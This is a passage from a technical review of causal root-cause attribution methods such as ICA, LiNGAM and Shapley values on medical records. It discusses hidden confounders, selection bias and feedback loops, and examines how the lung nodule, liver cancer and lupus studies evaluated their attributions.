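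Regressing the third train's delay on the second's leaves $S_3$, which is independent of the second train's delay, so the algorithm accepts it. Regressing the second train's delay on the first's leaves a remainder that still depends on the first train's delay, because snow contributes to both. No regression on the recorded delays can remove this dependence, so the algorithm leaves both delays as they are.

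With more features, the algorithm first regresses each feature on one other feature, then on two, and so on. Whenever the remainder is independent of every predictor in the regression, it replaces the original feature with the remainder and starts again with single predictors. It ends with one term for each feature and a graph that links the terms that are still dependent. Strobl and Lasko call the terms inducing terms, because some of them mix a feature's own source with other sources and hidden causes.

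The graph determines how to read each attribution. If a term has no links in the graph, it is a source, and its Shapley value is its causal contribution. The Shapley value of a linked term measures only how much the term helps to predict the diagnosis. In the example, the third train's own delay gets a causal attribution, while the first two trains get predictive ones. Reporting results this way seems sensible because readers can see which numbers have a causal interpretation.

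In Strobl and Lasko's experiments with hidden common causes, the algorithm outperformed the existing methods they tested, including Root Causal Inference and ICA. Its guarantee requires linear equations, non-Gaussian sources and no exact cancellations. The computation also grows quickly with the number of features that hidden causes connect.

The algorithm accounts for hidden causes shared by predictors, but a hidden cause of one feature and the diagnosis creates no dependence between features. In the example with $U$ and $W$, the algorithm would therefore leave $S_1$ unlinked and report its attribution as causal.

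### When the outcome affects the features

Let $Y$ be the severity of a disease and $X = Y + E$ the result of a blood test that the disease raises, where $Y$ and $E$ are independent with variance 1. In a causal model that includes only the features, the latent source of the test result is $X$ itself. Regressing $Y$ on $X$ gives a coefficient of ½, so a patient whose result is 4 units above average gets an attribution of 2, but a drug that corrected the result would not change the severity of the disease.

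With a continuous measure of severity and non-Gaussian variables, Direct LiNGAM could in principle detect that the arrow runs from $Y$ to $X$. But medical records usually contain only a diagnosis, so researchers have to rely on timing and medical knowledge.

A diagnostic label can't affect features recorded before anyone assigned it, but a doctor's earlier suspicion of the disease can. Lasko and colleagues note that early entries in a record may represent attempts to diagnose a disease or rule it out. A doctor who suspects cancer orders tests and later enters the diagnosis, so the suspicion is a common cause of the tests and the label.

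The Vanderbilt study timed its label carefully. Its features end on the date of the first billing code for a nodule, and a case counts as malignant if a code for lung malignancy appears 4 to 1,095 days later. The researchers excluded patients with an earlier malignancy code because their doctors presumably already knew the diagnosis. The later code can't have affected the features, but a tumour that was already growing could have.

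The label was also accurate. By the researchers' estimate, 98% of patients labelled malignant had a lung malignancy, and the labels found 93% of all such patients. The assumption becomes doubtful when an attribution to the label is read as an attribution to the cancer, although the label's accuracy makes that reading natural.

Barbero-Mota and colleagues summarize a second study from the group, in which a model predicted whether chart reviewers had labelled patients as having lupus, an autoimmune disease. The predictive sources included lupus treatments and kidney inflammation caused by lupus. These may well have caused the reviewers' labels, but they didn't cause the lupus.

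Researchers can reduce the problem by studying new cases and leaving a gap between the last recorded feature and the start of the outcome period. They can also lengthen the gap and compare the results. If a source predicts cancers diagnosed within a year but not in the third year, an existing tumour is a more likely explanation than a slow-acting cause.

### Selected records

Suppose two sources are each present in half of all patients, independently of each other, and a study includes only patients who have at least one. The three remaining combinations are equally common, and the sources now have a correlation of −0.5, because everyone without the first source has the second, while only half of those with the first do.

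If selection depends only on the two sources and the model includes both, their estimated effects can still be right, because selection doesn't change the outcome's distribution for given source values. But the baseline changes, and marginal and conditional attributions differ again.

The problem is worse if a hidden cause replaces the second source. Suppose the outcome occurs exactly when a hidden $U$ is present, and patients enter the study if they have $S_1$ or $U$. Everyone in the study without $S_1$ has the outcome, but only half of those with $S_1$ do. A model trained on these patients would predict half the risk for those with $S_1$, though $S_1$ has no effect in the whole population.

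Selection can also interfere with recovering the sources. In the first example, no linear transformation of the selected data gives two independent components, because these would have at least four combinations of values and only three remain. ICA would still return two components, but they would be dependent.

The Vanderbilt researchers learned their sources from patients with at least one billing code from a broad list of lung conditions. Many sources can lead to such a code, so a patient in this group without one lung disease is somewhat more likely to have another. The researchers also took more snapshots from longer records, which adds a second kind of selection. Lasko and colleagues report that the 630,037 snapshots came from 175,711 of the 269,099 records, so about a third of the records contributed none. If two chronic diseases both lengthen records, patients with both are overrepresented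 in the snapshots.

The researchers then computed attributions in a different group, patients with a nodule and no earlier cancer code. Even if the sources are perfectly independent in the first group, they may not be in the second. The absence of earlier cancer codes also changes how these patients express the cancer sources.

Analysts can check for dependence by retesting the source expressions in the group they want to explain. If they find any, they can report both marginal and conditional attributions. If they know how likely each kind of patient was to enter the study, they can also weight the records to resemble the original population. But they can't tell from the records how selection affected the relation between a source and a hidden cause.

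### Illness or medical care

Barbero-Mota and colleagues accept that a source may reflect a disease process, the way clinicians work or a mixture of both. Lasko and colleagues found that many signatures for the same disease differed by treatment, and suggest that some of these signatures may reflect different clinicians' preferences.

A latent source can cause the label without causing the disease that the label is meant to record. Suppose some doctors order more scans and therefore find slow-growing tumours that others miss. Their habit makes a cancer diagnosis more likely but doesn't cause cancer, so an attribution to it correctly explains the diagnosis but not the disease.

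*The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) examines whether analysts can separate physiology from the care process using the records alone. The first of the two strategies it studies uses a single data set and tries to divide the information in a laboratory test between the test's value and the decision to order it.

This fails if doctors order the test partly because of what they expect it to show, since the untested patients' values could then follow many different distributions. In one small example, two distributions agree on everything in the data, but the test's value and whether it was ordered together carry 0.247 bits of information about the outcome under one and 0.556 bits under the other. Filling in the missing values doesn't solve the problem. If analysts enter −1 for every untested patient, the value also records whether a doctor ordered the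 test.

The same concern applies to the Vanderbilt data, where population medians replace missing test results. Few tested patients would always have exactly the median value, so the filled-in value is largely a sign that nobody ordered the test.

The second strategy compares hospitals, on the theory that biology is the same everywhere and practice is not. Shahin and colleagues show with a sepsis example that this doesn't work either. An algorithm flags high-risk patients at two hospitals, and flagged patients die more often at the second. Two explanations fit the data equally well:

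| | Different patients (first / second hospital) | Different care (first / second hospital) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 30% / 70% | 34% / 66% |
| Error rate of the flag | 10% / 10% | 0% / 0% |
| Mortality with sepsis | 80% / 80% | 67.6% / 77.3% |
| Mortality without sepsis | 20% / 20% | 22.7% / 32.4% |
| Mortality among flagged patients | 67.6% / 77.3% | 67.6% / 77.3% |

In the first explanation, sepsis is equally deadly at both hospitals, and the difference of 9.6 percentage points arises because a flagged patient is more likely to have sepsis where sepsis is more common. In the second, the flag is always right and the hospitals differ in how well their patients do. More records of the same kind could not distinguish the two explanations. Agreement between hospitals wouldn't settle the matter either, because differences in biology and in patients can cancel out.

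Comparing hospitals can still refute the combined assumption that the biology is the same and that patients with the same flag are equally ill everywhere. Shahin and colleagues also describe what would restore identification, such as a test that every patient receives and that captures everything about the illness that matters for the outcome. If illness is either present or absent, two imperfect tests with independent errors are enough, provided that every patient gets both, the tests' error rates are the same at both hospitals, and the hospitals differ in how common the illness is. Random or planned changes in when doctors order tests would also help.

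These theorems apply to any fixed summary of the record, including source expressions, but they assume little about the hidden state behind it. ICA makes stronger assumptions, so it can recover more. If a doctor's habits vary independently of the patients' illnesses and affect the record linearly, ICA could recover them as a separate source. It can't separate the part of care that responds to an illness from the illness itself, because the two always appear together. In Lasko and colleagues' example, type 2 diabetes changes blood glucose, how often doctors measure it, and the probability of a metformin prescription, and a single signature contains all three.

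Signatures may therefore differ between hospitals even when the diseases are the same. Lasko and colleagues don't expect their signatures to transfer to other institutions, or even to the same institution later, although they think the source expressions might.

### Feedback loops

LiNGAM assumes that no feature affects itself through others, which rules out feedback loops. Suppose glucose, $X_1$, raises insulin, $X_2$, and insulin lowers glucose:

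$$X_1 = -0.5X_2 + S_1, \qquad X_2 = X_1 + S_2.$$

If the loop settles before anyone takes a measurement, both features are still linear functions of the sources, so ICA can recover the sources and their attributions remain valid. But matching sources to features becomes ambiguous. Solving each equation for the other variable gives

$$X_1 = X_2 - S_2, \qquad X_2 = -2X_1 + 2S_1.$$

This second version describes the same data, but the disturbance that entered glucose in the first version now enters insulin. An analyst would therefore draw opposite conclusions about the root cause from the two versions. Requiring the loop to settle rules out the second version, because each trip around its loop doubles a disturbance. If several loops overlap, this requirement may not be enough to single out one version.

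If variables in a feedback loop are measured before the loop settles, one mixing matrix no longer describes all the records. Measurements from a single time point can't reveal this, but repeated measurements can show which variable changed first. Loops through treatment are harder to handle, because a disease leads to a treatment, which changes the disease. The outcome then affects the features, so an analysis has to follow both over time.

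### Checks that researchers can run

The most direct check is to test whether the recovered sources are independent. ICA makes them uncorrelated in the data it learns from, so the test needs to detect other kinds of dependence, such as a correlation between their squares. With 2,000 sources there are 1,999,000 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold about 100,000 would fail by chance. Some patients also contribute several snapshots, so ordinary tests find dependence too often. Reporting how strong the dependence is is therefore more useful than counting failures. Even if the sources are independent of each other, they may still be related to hidden causes of the outcome.

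Refitting the outcome model shows whether the attributions depend on arbitrary choices. Lasko and colleagues trained each of three types of model 100 times with different random seeds. The random forest and XGBoost predicted about equally well, but they ranked the sources differently, and XGBoost's largest attributions were about ten times the random forest's. The researchers conclude that at least two of the three models are wrong in many cases.

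They considered the random forest's results the most clinically plausible. Doctors' judgment is a reasonable guide, but if it helps to choose the model, later agreement between the model and medical knowledge is weaker evidence. The 100 seeds varied only the outcome models. FastICA also depends on a random starting point, so an analyst should rerun it from different starting points and check whether it finds the same signatures.

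Stable results are necessary but far from sufficient, because in the example with $U$ and $W$, every good model would give $S_1$ the same false credit regardless of its training seed.

Negative controls can detect some hidden causes. A negative control is an outcome that the source can't affect but that a suspected hidden cause might. If the control $N$ equals $U$ plus unrelated noise, regressing $N$ on $S_1$ gives a coefficient of 0.5, although $S_1$ can't affect $N$. The association between $S_1$ and the real outcome may therefore not be causal either. An event that happened before the source could have acted is often a good negative control. A coefficient of zero is less informative, because the hidden cause may not affect the control.

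*ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values to study confounding. Suppose survival is 3 percentage points higher among patients who received a cancer drug than among those who didn't, but 8 points higher after adjusting for all the recorded variables. The method divides the −5-point difference among those variables. Tumour stage might get a large share if doctors mostly prescribe the drug to patients with advanced disease.

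The method assumes that the recorded variables include all the confounders, so it can't detect a hidden confounder $U$. It could still help judge how large the effect of $U$ might be. If the strongest known confounder shifts a comparison by 2 points, a hidden one that shifts it by 10 seems less likely, though not impossible.

Sensitivity analysis uses this kind of reasoning to ask how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion. D'Amour recommends it as an alternative to estimating a single effect, and in *Comment* (2019) suggests that the deconfounder's description of shared confounding could contribute to it. In the example with $S_1 = U + W$, let $\gamma$ be the effect of $U$ on the outcome and $\tau$ the true effect of $S_1$. The regression coefficient is $\tau + \gamma/2$. If an analyst observes a coefficient of 1, the true effect could be any of these:

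| Assumed effect of the hidden cause, $\gamma$ | Implied effect of the source, $\tau$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 |

The data can't show which row is correct, but a doctor may know whether a hidden cause of the strength given in a row is plausible. Shahin and colleagues do a similar calculation for the two hospitals. If the flag is wrong in 2% of patients, differences between the patients can explain a gap of at most 2.9 percentage points. For them to explain the observed gap of 9.6 points, the error rate would have to be at least 6.3%. A separate study of the flag's accuracy could then support or weaken this explanation.

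Small attributions are especially vulnerable to unmeasured confounding. Lasko and colleagues report that the largest effect of any source on any patient in the test set, averaged over the 100 seeds, was less than 3 percentage points. If unmeasured factors made risk differ by 3 points between patients with high and average values of that source, that would be enough to explain the effect.

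## Comparing the attributions with known causes

To find out whether source attributions identify causes, researchers have to compare them with causes they already know. In their tutorial, Barbero-Mota and colleagues call this an unsolved problem, because nobody knows a patient's true sources or how the patient would have fared without one of them. Researchers have used several substitutes:

| Origin of the known answer | What agreement shows | What it leaves open |
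|---|---|---|
| A simulation | The algorithm works when the simulated assumptions hold | Whether real records satisfy those assumptions |
| A real intervention, such as switching off a gene | The method can find where a disturbance entered | Whether the disturbance causes a disease |
| A causal graph drawn by experts | The method agrees with a calculation that assumes the graph | Whether the graph and equations are right |
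| A list of causes from the medical literature | The important sources resemble known risk factors | Whether changing a source would change a patient's risk |
| The outcomes that a model predicts | The sources contain useful information | Whether that information is causal |

### Simulated patients

Strobl and Lasko first tested Root Causal Inference on 900 simulated datasets. They drew random causal graphs over 10, 50 or 100 variables, gave them linear effects and non-Gaussian sources, and made the diagnosis depend on the variables through a logistic function. The data therefore met all the method's assumptions.

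For each simulated patient, a score called rank-biased overlap measured how closely the method's ranking of the root causes matched the true ranking. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and depends mostly on the top of the list. Suppose a patient has two root causes, A with a Shapley value of 3 and B with a value of 1. A method that ranks A first, an irrelevant variable C second and B third scores 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × ½ = 0.875. A method that ranks C first and A second scores only 0.125.

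| Records | Variables | Root Causal Inference | ICA with a random forest | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.755 | 0.416 | 0.591 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.472 | 0.166 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.798 | 0.274 | 0.682 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.976 | 0.597 | 0.726 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.945 | 0.565 | 0.707 |

With at least 1,000 records, Root Causal Inference was clearly the most accurate. With 100 records, it was still the most accurate for 10 variables but only tied with the best alternatives for 50 or 100 variables.

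Part of the lead comes from the choice of target. The best other method identifies variables directly connected to the diagnosis, so in the train example it would attribute the passenger's complaint to the third train. That answer is correct for a different question, but it would get a low score here. The t-test, another competitor, gives every patient the same ranking, so it can't match a ground truth that differs between patients.

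The comparison with ICA doesn't isolate how well each method recovers the sources either. Strobl and Lasko ranked the ICA sources by a random forest's importance measure and had to assign each source to a feature, while Root Causal Inference used a logistic regression like the one that had generated the diagnosis. In a later benchmark of 1,000 simulated single-cell datasets, Strobl used logistic regression for both methods, and the two had practically identical errors. This suggests that the 2022 gap came more from the steps after recovering the sources. However, counting noise in the later data hurt both methods and could have hidden a real difference between them.

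### Simulations that break an assumption

For *Sample-Specific Root Causal Inference with Latent Variables*, Strobl and Lasko simulated 1,080 datasets with 15 variables and hid up to 20% of them. The hidden variables were common causes of at least two recorded features. With 100,000 records, the rank overlap was as follows:

| Share of variables hidden | Root Causal Inference | Extract Errors with Latents |
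|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.993 | 0.980 |
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.961 |
| 20% | 0.811 | 0.938 |

More records hardly improved Root Causal Inference when some variables were hidden. With 20% of variables hidden, it scored 0.784 on 1,000 records and 0.811 on 100,000. The newer algorithm, designed for hidden causes, needed about 10,000 records to outperform it.

The reference values are biased somewhat towards the newer algorithm. When hidden causes mix several sources, the "true" value in this benchmark is the Shapley value of the mixture, which is what Extract Errors with Latents is designed to estimate. The benchmark also leaves out the most worrying case, a hidden cause of just one feature and the diagnosis, which neither algorithm can detect. Every hidden variable in the datasets affected at least two features.

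Measurement error has a similar effect. In Strobl's single-cell benchmark with 12 genes, using ten times as many cells cut the average error by 43% for the method that models counting noise but didn't help Root Causal Inference. Strobl and Gamazon (2025), in *Discovering root causal genes with high-throughput perturbations*, simulated 30 larger datasets with about 2,500 genes each. LiNGAM struggled to beat ordinary multivariate regression on these datasets, which they attribute to measurement error. Hospital records also contain a lot of measurement error, so the scores above 0.9 in the first benchmark are probably close to a best case.

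### Faults added on purpose

*Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis* (Yokoyama, Shingaki and colleagues, 2024) presents CD-RCA, a method that explains why a forecasting model made an unusually large error. The paper tests the method by adding a fault to simulated data and checking whether CD-RCA finds it.

CD-RCA treats the forecasting error as a variable in a causal graph, alongside the inputs and the target. It estimates the graph, fits an equation for each variable and takes the residuals as the sources. It then uses the Shapley method of Budhathoki and colleagues to divide the error's outlier score among the sources.

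In the first test, $X_1$ affected $X_2$, which affected the target. A large disturbance added to $X_1$ at one time point spread through this chain. CD-RCA correctly gave $X_1$ the largest attribution, while five methods that ignore causal structure almost never did. Most of them chose $X_2$, because $X_2$ alone is enough to predict the target. This is good evidence that attribution to sources can find the first variable in a causal chain when a feature-based method finds only the last one before the target.

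Yokoyama and colleagues then varied the size of the disturbance and the strength of the effects, this time giving the method the true graph and explaining an outlier in an ordinary variable. They found two situations in which it often missed the variable they had disturbed:

- The disturbance was smaller than the average background noise.
- The disturbed variable had almost no total effect on the target.

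The second situation is arguably a success. If $X_1$ has no effect on the target, a disturbance in $X_1$ can't explain an unusual target value, and an attribution near zero is correct. The researchers counted it as a miss because they had defined the root cause as the place where they added the disturbance. The first situation matters more for medicine, where several shocks of ordinary size may add up to a disease.

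They also tested what happens if the causal graph is wrong. With a disturbance of 0.5, equal to the average noise, the method found the right variable in about 66% of cases, and with a disturbance of 0.9 it did so in 99%. Adding one, two or three false arrows to the graph made no difference. This is only limited reassurance, because the test never removed or reversed arrows. A false arrow that creates no loop only gives a variable an extra parent that is irrelevant once the true parents are known, and a regression with enough data will give that parent an effect of about zero. Reversing an arrow would do more harm, because the effect would then be among the variables used to calculate the cause's source.

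In the real-world test, Yokoyama and colleagues used CD-RCA to explain the five largest errors of a model that makes hour-ahead forecasts of the flow of water into the Taisetsu Dam in northern Japan. CD-RCA attributed the errors mostly to soil water at two measuring points upstream of the dam, which makes geographical sense. But nobody knows what caused the errors, and a simple z-score, which measures how far each variable is from its average, picked the same two variables in the same order. CD-RCA also assumes that there are no hidden common causes, and a storm that reaches several measuring points at once could easily be one.

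### Switching off genes

Biologists can create a known cause in real cells. In an experiment called Perturb-seq, they use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disturb one chosen gene in each cell and measure the activity of many genes. A root cause method should be able to identify the chosen gene when that information is withheld.

*Causal Intelligence for Constraint-Aware Intervention Design to Induce State Transitions* (2026) reports such a test on melanoma cells, using a method called COAST. The researchers estimated a causal graph over 36 genes and looked for the intervention that would best explain the difference between edited and unedited cells. In all three case studies, COAST ranked the gene that had been knocked out first. Random guessing would get all three right about once in 47,000 attempts.

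But random guessing is a weak baseline, because switching off a gene often changes that gene's own activity more than any other's. *Identifying biological perturbation targets through causal differential networks* (2024) addresses this in five Perturb-seq datasets by keeping only perturbations that significantly changed more than 10 genes, including the target. It also reports that its method identifies trivial perturbations almost perfectly. A fair test should therefore include the simple rule of picking the gene whose activity changed the most.

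COAST ranks genes by how often it selects them as intervention targets while varying a penalty, so its success isn't direct evidence for Shapley attributions. The same experiments could provide such evidence if a researcher recovered the sources from unedited cells, computed them for edited cells and checked whether the edited gene's source got the largest attribution. The outcome would have to be something measured in the cells, such as whether they survive. The test would still be imperfect, because a knockout replaces the gene's equation, while the theory describes an unusual source value in an unchanged equation.

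Strobl and Gamazon use Perturb-seq differently. Their algorithm learns from the experiments which genes affect which others and applies this knowledge to patients, so the experiments are an input to the method, not a test of it. Their score for a gene is also not a Shapley value. It is the absolute change in the expected outcome when one learns the gene's activity after already knowing its causes:

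$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid PA_i, X_i] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid PA_i]\,\bigr|.$$

They applied the algorithm to 513 people in a study of macular degeneration, an eye disease of old age. Age scored more than twice as high as any gene, and they concluded that the algorithm had correctly detected age as a root cause. But age has no causes in the graph, so its score reduces to $|\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i] - \mathbb{E}[Y]|$, an ordinary measure of association, and any method that can detect a correlation would have passed this check.

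### Real data with an assumed answer

Strobl and Lasko also tested Root Causal Inference on two medical datasets for which they had to construct the correct answer themselves. The first covers 258 patients with primary biliary cholangitis, an autoimmune disease that destroys the small bile ducts in the liver. The task was to find the root causes of death among variables such as age, cholesterol, copper and bilirubin, a waste product that builds up when the liver fails.

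Strobl and Lasko decided that only age and bilirubin cause death, and ranked bilirubin first if it is at least 2 mg/dL and age first otherwise. Root Causal Inference agreed with this reference better than the other methods did. However, the reference has only two possible rankings, both of the same two variables. A method that ranked bilirubin first and age second for every patient would get full marks for patients with high bilirubin and half marks for everyone else. Strobl and Lasko excluded the other variables because trials hadn't consistently shown that changing them lowers mortality, which is weaker than evidence that they have no effect.

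The second dataset comes from the Framingham Heart Study, which followed 2,031 people through three rounds of measurements. The diagnosis was being overweight in the first round. Causes can't come after their effects, so a good method should rank first-round variables above later ones, even when it isn't given the round each variable came from. Root Causal Inference did this best.

Strobl and Lasko didn't know which first-round variables really cause excess weight, so they ranked the variables by how high each person's values were. This ranking treats blood pressure and blood sugar as causes of being overweight, although doctors generally believe that excess weight raises both. The test shows that the method can distinguish early measurements from late ones, but a method could do this well and still confuse causes with effects within the first round.

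In later tests, Strobl and Lasko calculated the reference values from an assumed causal graph. A physician drew the graph for 768 patients in a diabetes dataset, and they obtained the "true" sources by linear regression of each variable on its parents. Extract Errors with Latents had a rank overlap with the reference 10.7 percentage points higher than the next best method. This comparison favors methods that assume linear equations, because the reference values depend on the same assumption.

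The same paper includes a test on 7,466 immune cells, in which biologists had measured 11 proteins and related molecules under nine experimental conditions. These conditions could have served as known interventions, but Strobl and Lasko standardized the measurements within each condition, which removes differences in average level between conditions. They also generated the outcome artificially from one to three of the measured molecules.

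Strobl took the graphs for two cancer datasets from KEGG, a public database of biological pathways. The reference values came from negative binomial regressions on those graphs, and the method that performed best, by a large margin on both datasets, uses the same kind of regression. These tests show that the method can come close to the reference values without being given the graph, but not that the reference values are correct.

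### The liver cancer study

The clinical work began with liver disease. Lasko and Mesa (2019), in *Computational Phenotype Discovery via Probabilistic Independence*, applied ICA to 30,000 Vanderbilt records with 2,314 variables and extracted 500 sources, a number they chose arbitrarily. An expert clearly recognized about 80–90% of the signatures as specific disease patterns. Some signatures separated early from late stages of the same disease.

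They then trained a random forest to predict whether a patient's record would contain a code for liver cancer exactly 10 years later. Only 197 of the 40,398 cases were positive. The model reached an AUC of 0.76, which means it gave a random positive case a higher risk than a random negative one 76% of the time.

The most important sources matched the leading causes of liver transplants, in the right order. This is an encouraging result, especially so long before the diagnosis, but there are several reasons for caution:

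- The reference list concerns transplants. Many of the same diseases lead to transplants and to liver cancer, but the two lists needn't have the same order.
- The researchers used the random forest's general importance measure, not Shapley values, so they didn't test explanations for individual patients.
- A source can be important because it shares a cause with liver cancer. Heavy drinking that nobody recorded could make several sources predictive.

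Lasko and Mesa write that their findings "suggest (but do not prove)" a reasonable correspondence to disease mechanisms. Later papers describe the result more confidently. In the single-cell paper, Strobl writes that Lasko and Mesa's study "correctly recovered the top five root causes of hepatocellular carcinoma", the most common liver cancer.

Lasko and Mesa also chose not to judge their latent sources by predictive accuracy. A powerful model can predict well from many different descriptions of the same patient, so good predictions don't show that a description corresponds to real mechanisms.

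### Lung nodules: finding a cause and ranking it

The lung nodule study is a much larger test against medical knowledge. Lasko and colleagues evaluated their 2,000 sources on 13,252 patients with a nodule and no earlier cancer, of whom 767 turned out to have a malignant one. They looked for signatures that matched each of the 13 causes of malignant nodules and 23 causes of benign ones in a published list.

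Twelve of the 13 malignant causes had a match, but only 7 of the 23 benign ones did. Many of the unmatched benign causes are rare. Doctors also seldom investigate exactly what a nodule is once they know it's harmless, so the records contain little to learn from.

Four of the 12 matched causes are lung cancers of different cell types, and the same three signatures match all four. Those signatures differ by tumour location, not cell type. Counting lung cancer once would give 9 matches out of 10.

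A match shows that ICA found a pattern that clinicians recognize. It says nothing about whether that pattern affects the outcome, because the researchers learned the signatures without using the outcome at all. For that, we need the attributions:

| Listed cause | Matching signatures | Rank of the best match among 2,000 sources | Its average positive attribution, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
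| Lung cancer | 3 | 2 | 1.36 |
| Bladder and similar cancers | 1 | 8 | 0.34 |
| Melanoma | 4 | 47 | 0.097 |
| Kidney cancer | 6 | 94 | 0.058 |
| Head and neck cancer | 10 | 129 | 0.046 |
| Breast cancer | 19 | 184 | 0.035 |
| Colon cancer | 3 | 559 | 0.015 |
| Sarcoma | 3 | 678 | 0.013 |
| Germ cell tumour | 1 | 1,063 | 0.009 |

(Lasko and colleagues count ranks from zero, so these are one higher than theirs.)

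Only 5 of the 13 listed causes, bladder cancer and the four types of lung cancer, have a match among the top 20 sources. Twelve have a matching signature among all 2,000.

The list is a poor test of the attributions because a correct model might rank many of its entries low. The study excluded patients with earlier cancer codes, so a known breast cancer couldn't have explained anyone's nodule. Splitting breast cancer among 19 signatures also lowers the rank of each one. If all 19 had as large an effect as the strongest, their effects would add up to about 0.67 points, enough to tie for fourth place.

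### The top 20 sources

Lasko and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with the 20 sources that contributed most to predictions of malignancy and looking for evidence about each.

| Evidence | Number of sources | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| On the published list | 6 | Upper lobe cancer, bladder cancer |
| At least moderate support elsewhere | 7 | COPD, nicotine dependence |
| Weak or mixed support | 3 | Pregnancy with raised blood sugar |
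| No support found | 4 | Record length, unrecorded race |

Five of the six listed sources are cancers, four of them in the lungs or airways. Cancer explains why a nodule is malignant, but it's close to the outcome itself. The sixth is histoplasmosis, a fungal infection listed as a cause of benign nodules. The researchers count it because the opposite value of the source raises the predicted risk of malignancy. Three sources outside the list are more interesting successes. COPD ranked first, and two sources related to smoking were also in the top 20. All three are plausible causes that come before the cancer.

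Of the four sources without support, at least three may reflect record-keeping. One represents the length of the record, one consists mostly of a vague billing code for lung disorders, and one combines unrecorded race with a trace of respiratory infection. The fourth is an ordinary postpartum pattern.

In the paper's abstract, Lasko and colleagues write that the 14 unlisted sources "had supporting evidence in the literature", but according to their results, 10 did. In the tutorial, Barbero-Mota and colleagues give the correct count but describe the four unsupported sources as plausible enough to deserve further investigation, without mentioning that one is a proxy for record length. They also report the 92% success rate for malignant causes but not the 30% rate for benign ones.

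The results for benign nodules look weaker. Six of the top 20 sources again count as listed causes, but five of these are the malignant sources with the opposite sign. The sixth is a broad mixture of congenital anomalies, and the researchers rate some of the evidence for it as weak.

The researchers searched the literature after seeing which sources the model had chosen. Medical studies link cancer to many conditions, so some of the support could be coincidental. It would help to have experts grade the top 20 sources mixed with 20 randomly chosen ones, without knowing which were which. The result would be much more convincing if 13 of the model's sources had at least moderate support and only three of the random ones did.

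### Accuracy and reversed signs

With a random forest, the model trained on sources had an AUC of 0.788, against 0.738 for one trained on the original features. The p-value was 0.058, just above the usual threshold for significance. Even a significant difference wouldn't have shown that the sources are causes, because a model can predict very well from features that aren't causes, such as yellow fingers. The comparison also favors the sources, as Lasko and colleagues acknowledge, because they learned the signatures from about 269,000 records, while the feature model could learn only from the much smaller group with nodules.

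The strangest result was that patients with a *negative* expression of the lung cancer sources had a higher predicted risk of malignancy. Lasko and colleagues trace this to records that partly match a cancer signature but lack the cancer codes.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that one unit of a cancer source raises cancer codes by 1 and symptoms by 0.5, and that one unit of another lung disease raises symptoms by 1 and cancer codes by 0.5. Let a patient have symptoms 1 unit above average and an average level of cancer codes. The source expressions $s_c$ and $s_o$ must then satisfy

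$$s_c + 0.5\,s_o = 0, \qquad 0.5\,s_c + s_o = 1,$$

so $s_c = -0.67$ and $s_o = 1.33$. The patient gets a negative value for cancer because the symptoms have to be explained without any cancer codes. If the symptoms are twice as bad, the value is twice as negative.

Lasko and colleagues conclude that the model had detected undiagnosed cancer. As evidence, they show that patients who later developed upper lobe, lower lobe or bladder cancer mostly had negative values of the matching source. For bladder cancer, only patients with negative values had malignant nodules, although there were few of them. Many patients without cancer also had negative values, so a single source is weak evidence about any one patient.

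If the attribution were a causal effect, more of the lung cancer source would lower the risk of lung cancer. More likely, a negative value is a sign of a tumour that was already there. Detecting the tumour early would be valuable, but it wouldn't identify a cause. This is perhaps the clearest case in the study of an attribution that explains the prediction well but makes no sense as an effect on the disease.

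The three types of outcome model disagreed about the sources, and the researchers judged the random forest's results the most clinically plausible. This makes the random forest's agreement with the literature less convincing.

### Lupus

*A data-driven approach to discover and quantify systemic lupus erythematosus etiological heterogeneity* (Barbero Mota, Still and colleagues, 2025) repeated the procedure with 63,775 patients who had taken a blood test common in autoimmune disease. It again extracted 2,000 sources, from 7,947 features. Experts reviewed the charts of a smaller group and identified 490 patients with lupus and 261 "near misses", whose records contained a lupus code but who didn't meet the study's definition of lupus.

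The original features gave better predictions here than the sources with all four types of model that the researchers tried, and the difference was statistically significant. For the type they chose, a penalized logistic regression, the AUC on the test patients was 0.92 with features and 0.88 with sources. That model's probabilities were better calibrated (closer to the actual frequencies) with sources, but those of XGBoost, another of the four, were better calibrated with features.

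Neither this result nor the lung result is evidence about whether the attributions are causal. An effect of lupus can be an excellent predictor of it, and a model restricted to true causes might well predict less accurately. The researchers suggest that the result may also arise because 2,000 sources are too few and some of them mix several true sources.

The final model used five sources, and another 14 appeared when the researchers retrained it on random resamples of the patients. Most made clinical sense. Of the original five, two represented patients with many lupus codes, one represented kidney inflammation and one represented typical laboratory results. The fifth consisted mainly of codes for toxic maculopathy, a very rare form of eye damage.

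When the researchers read the notes, they found that these patients generally didn't have the eye disease. They were taking hydroxychloroquine, a common lupus drug that can damage the retina, and their doctors entered the code so that insurance would pay for a yearly eye examination. The source is a real discovery about the records, and one that would have been hard to anticipate. But its causal path to the label runs from lupus to the drug, from the drug to the insurance code, and from the record to the reviewers' decision, so removing the code wouldn't affect a patient's lupus.

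Barbero Mota and colleagues accept the lower accuracy because they consider the explanations more useful, and they illustrate this with one near miss. The patient had more than 30 years of autoimmune diagnoses, with codes for both lupus and rheumatoid arthritis, and the doctors had disagreed. A rheumatologist finally concluded that the patient had lupus only in the skin, which didn't count as a case in the study.

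Both models wrongly predicted lupus for this patient, the source model with a probability of 0.82 and the feature model with 0.76. In the source model, the laboratory, kidney and eye code sources lowered the probability slightly, but the two sources dominated by lupus codes raised it by more. The researchers argue that a doctor would learn more from this explanation than from the feature model's mixture of codes and test results. They may be right, but they didn't ask doctors to compare the two explanations or measure whether either helped anyone notice the mistake.

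The two sources that misled the model have positive Shapley values, so under the definition the researchers use, they are root causes of the model's lupus label for this patient. The reviewers had given the patient the opposite label.
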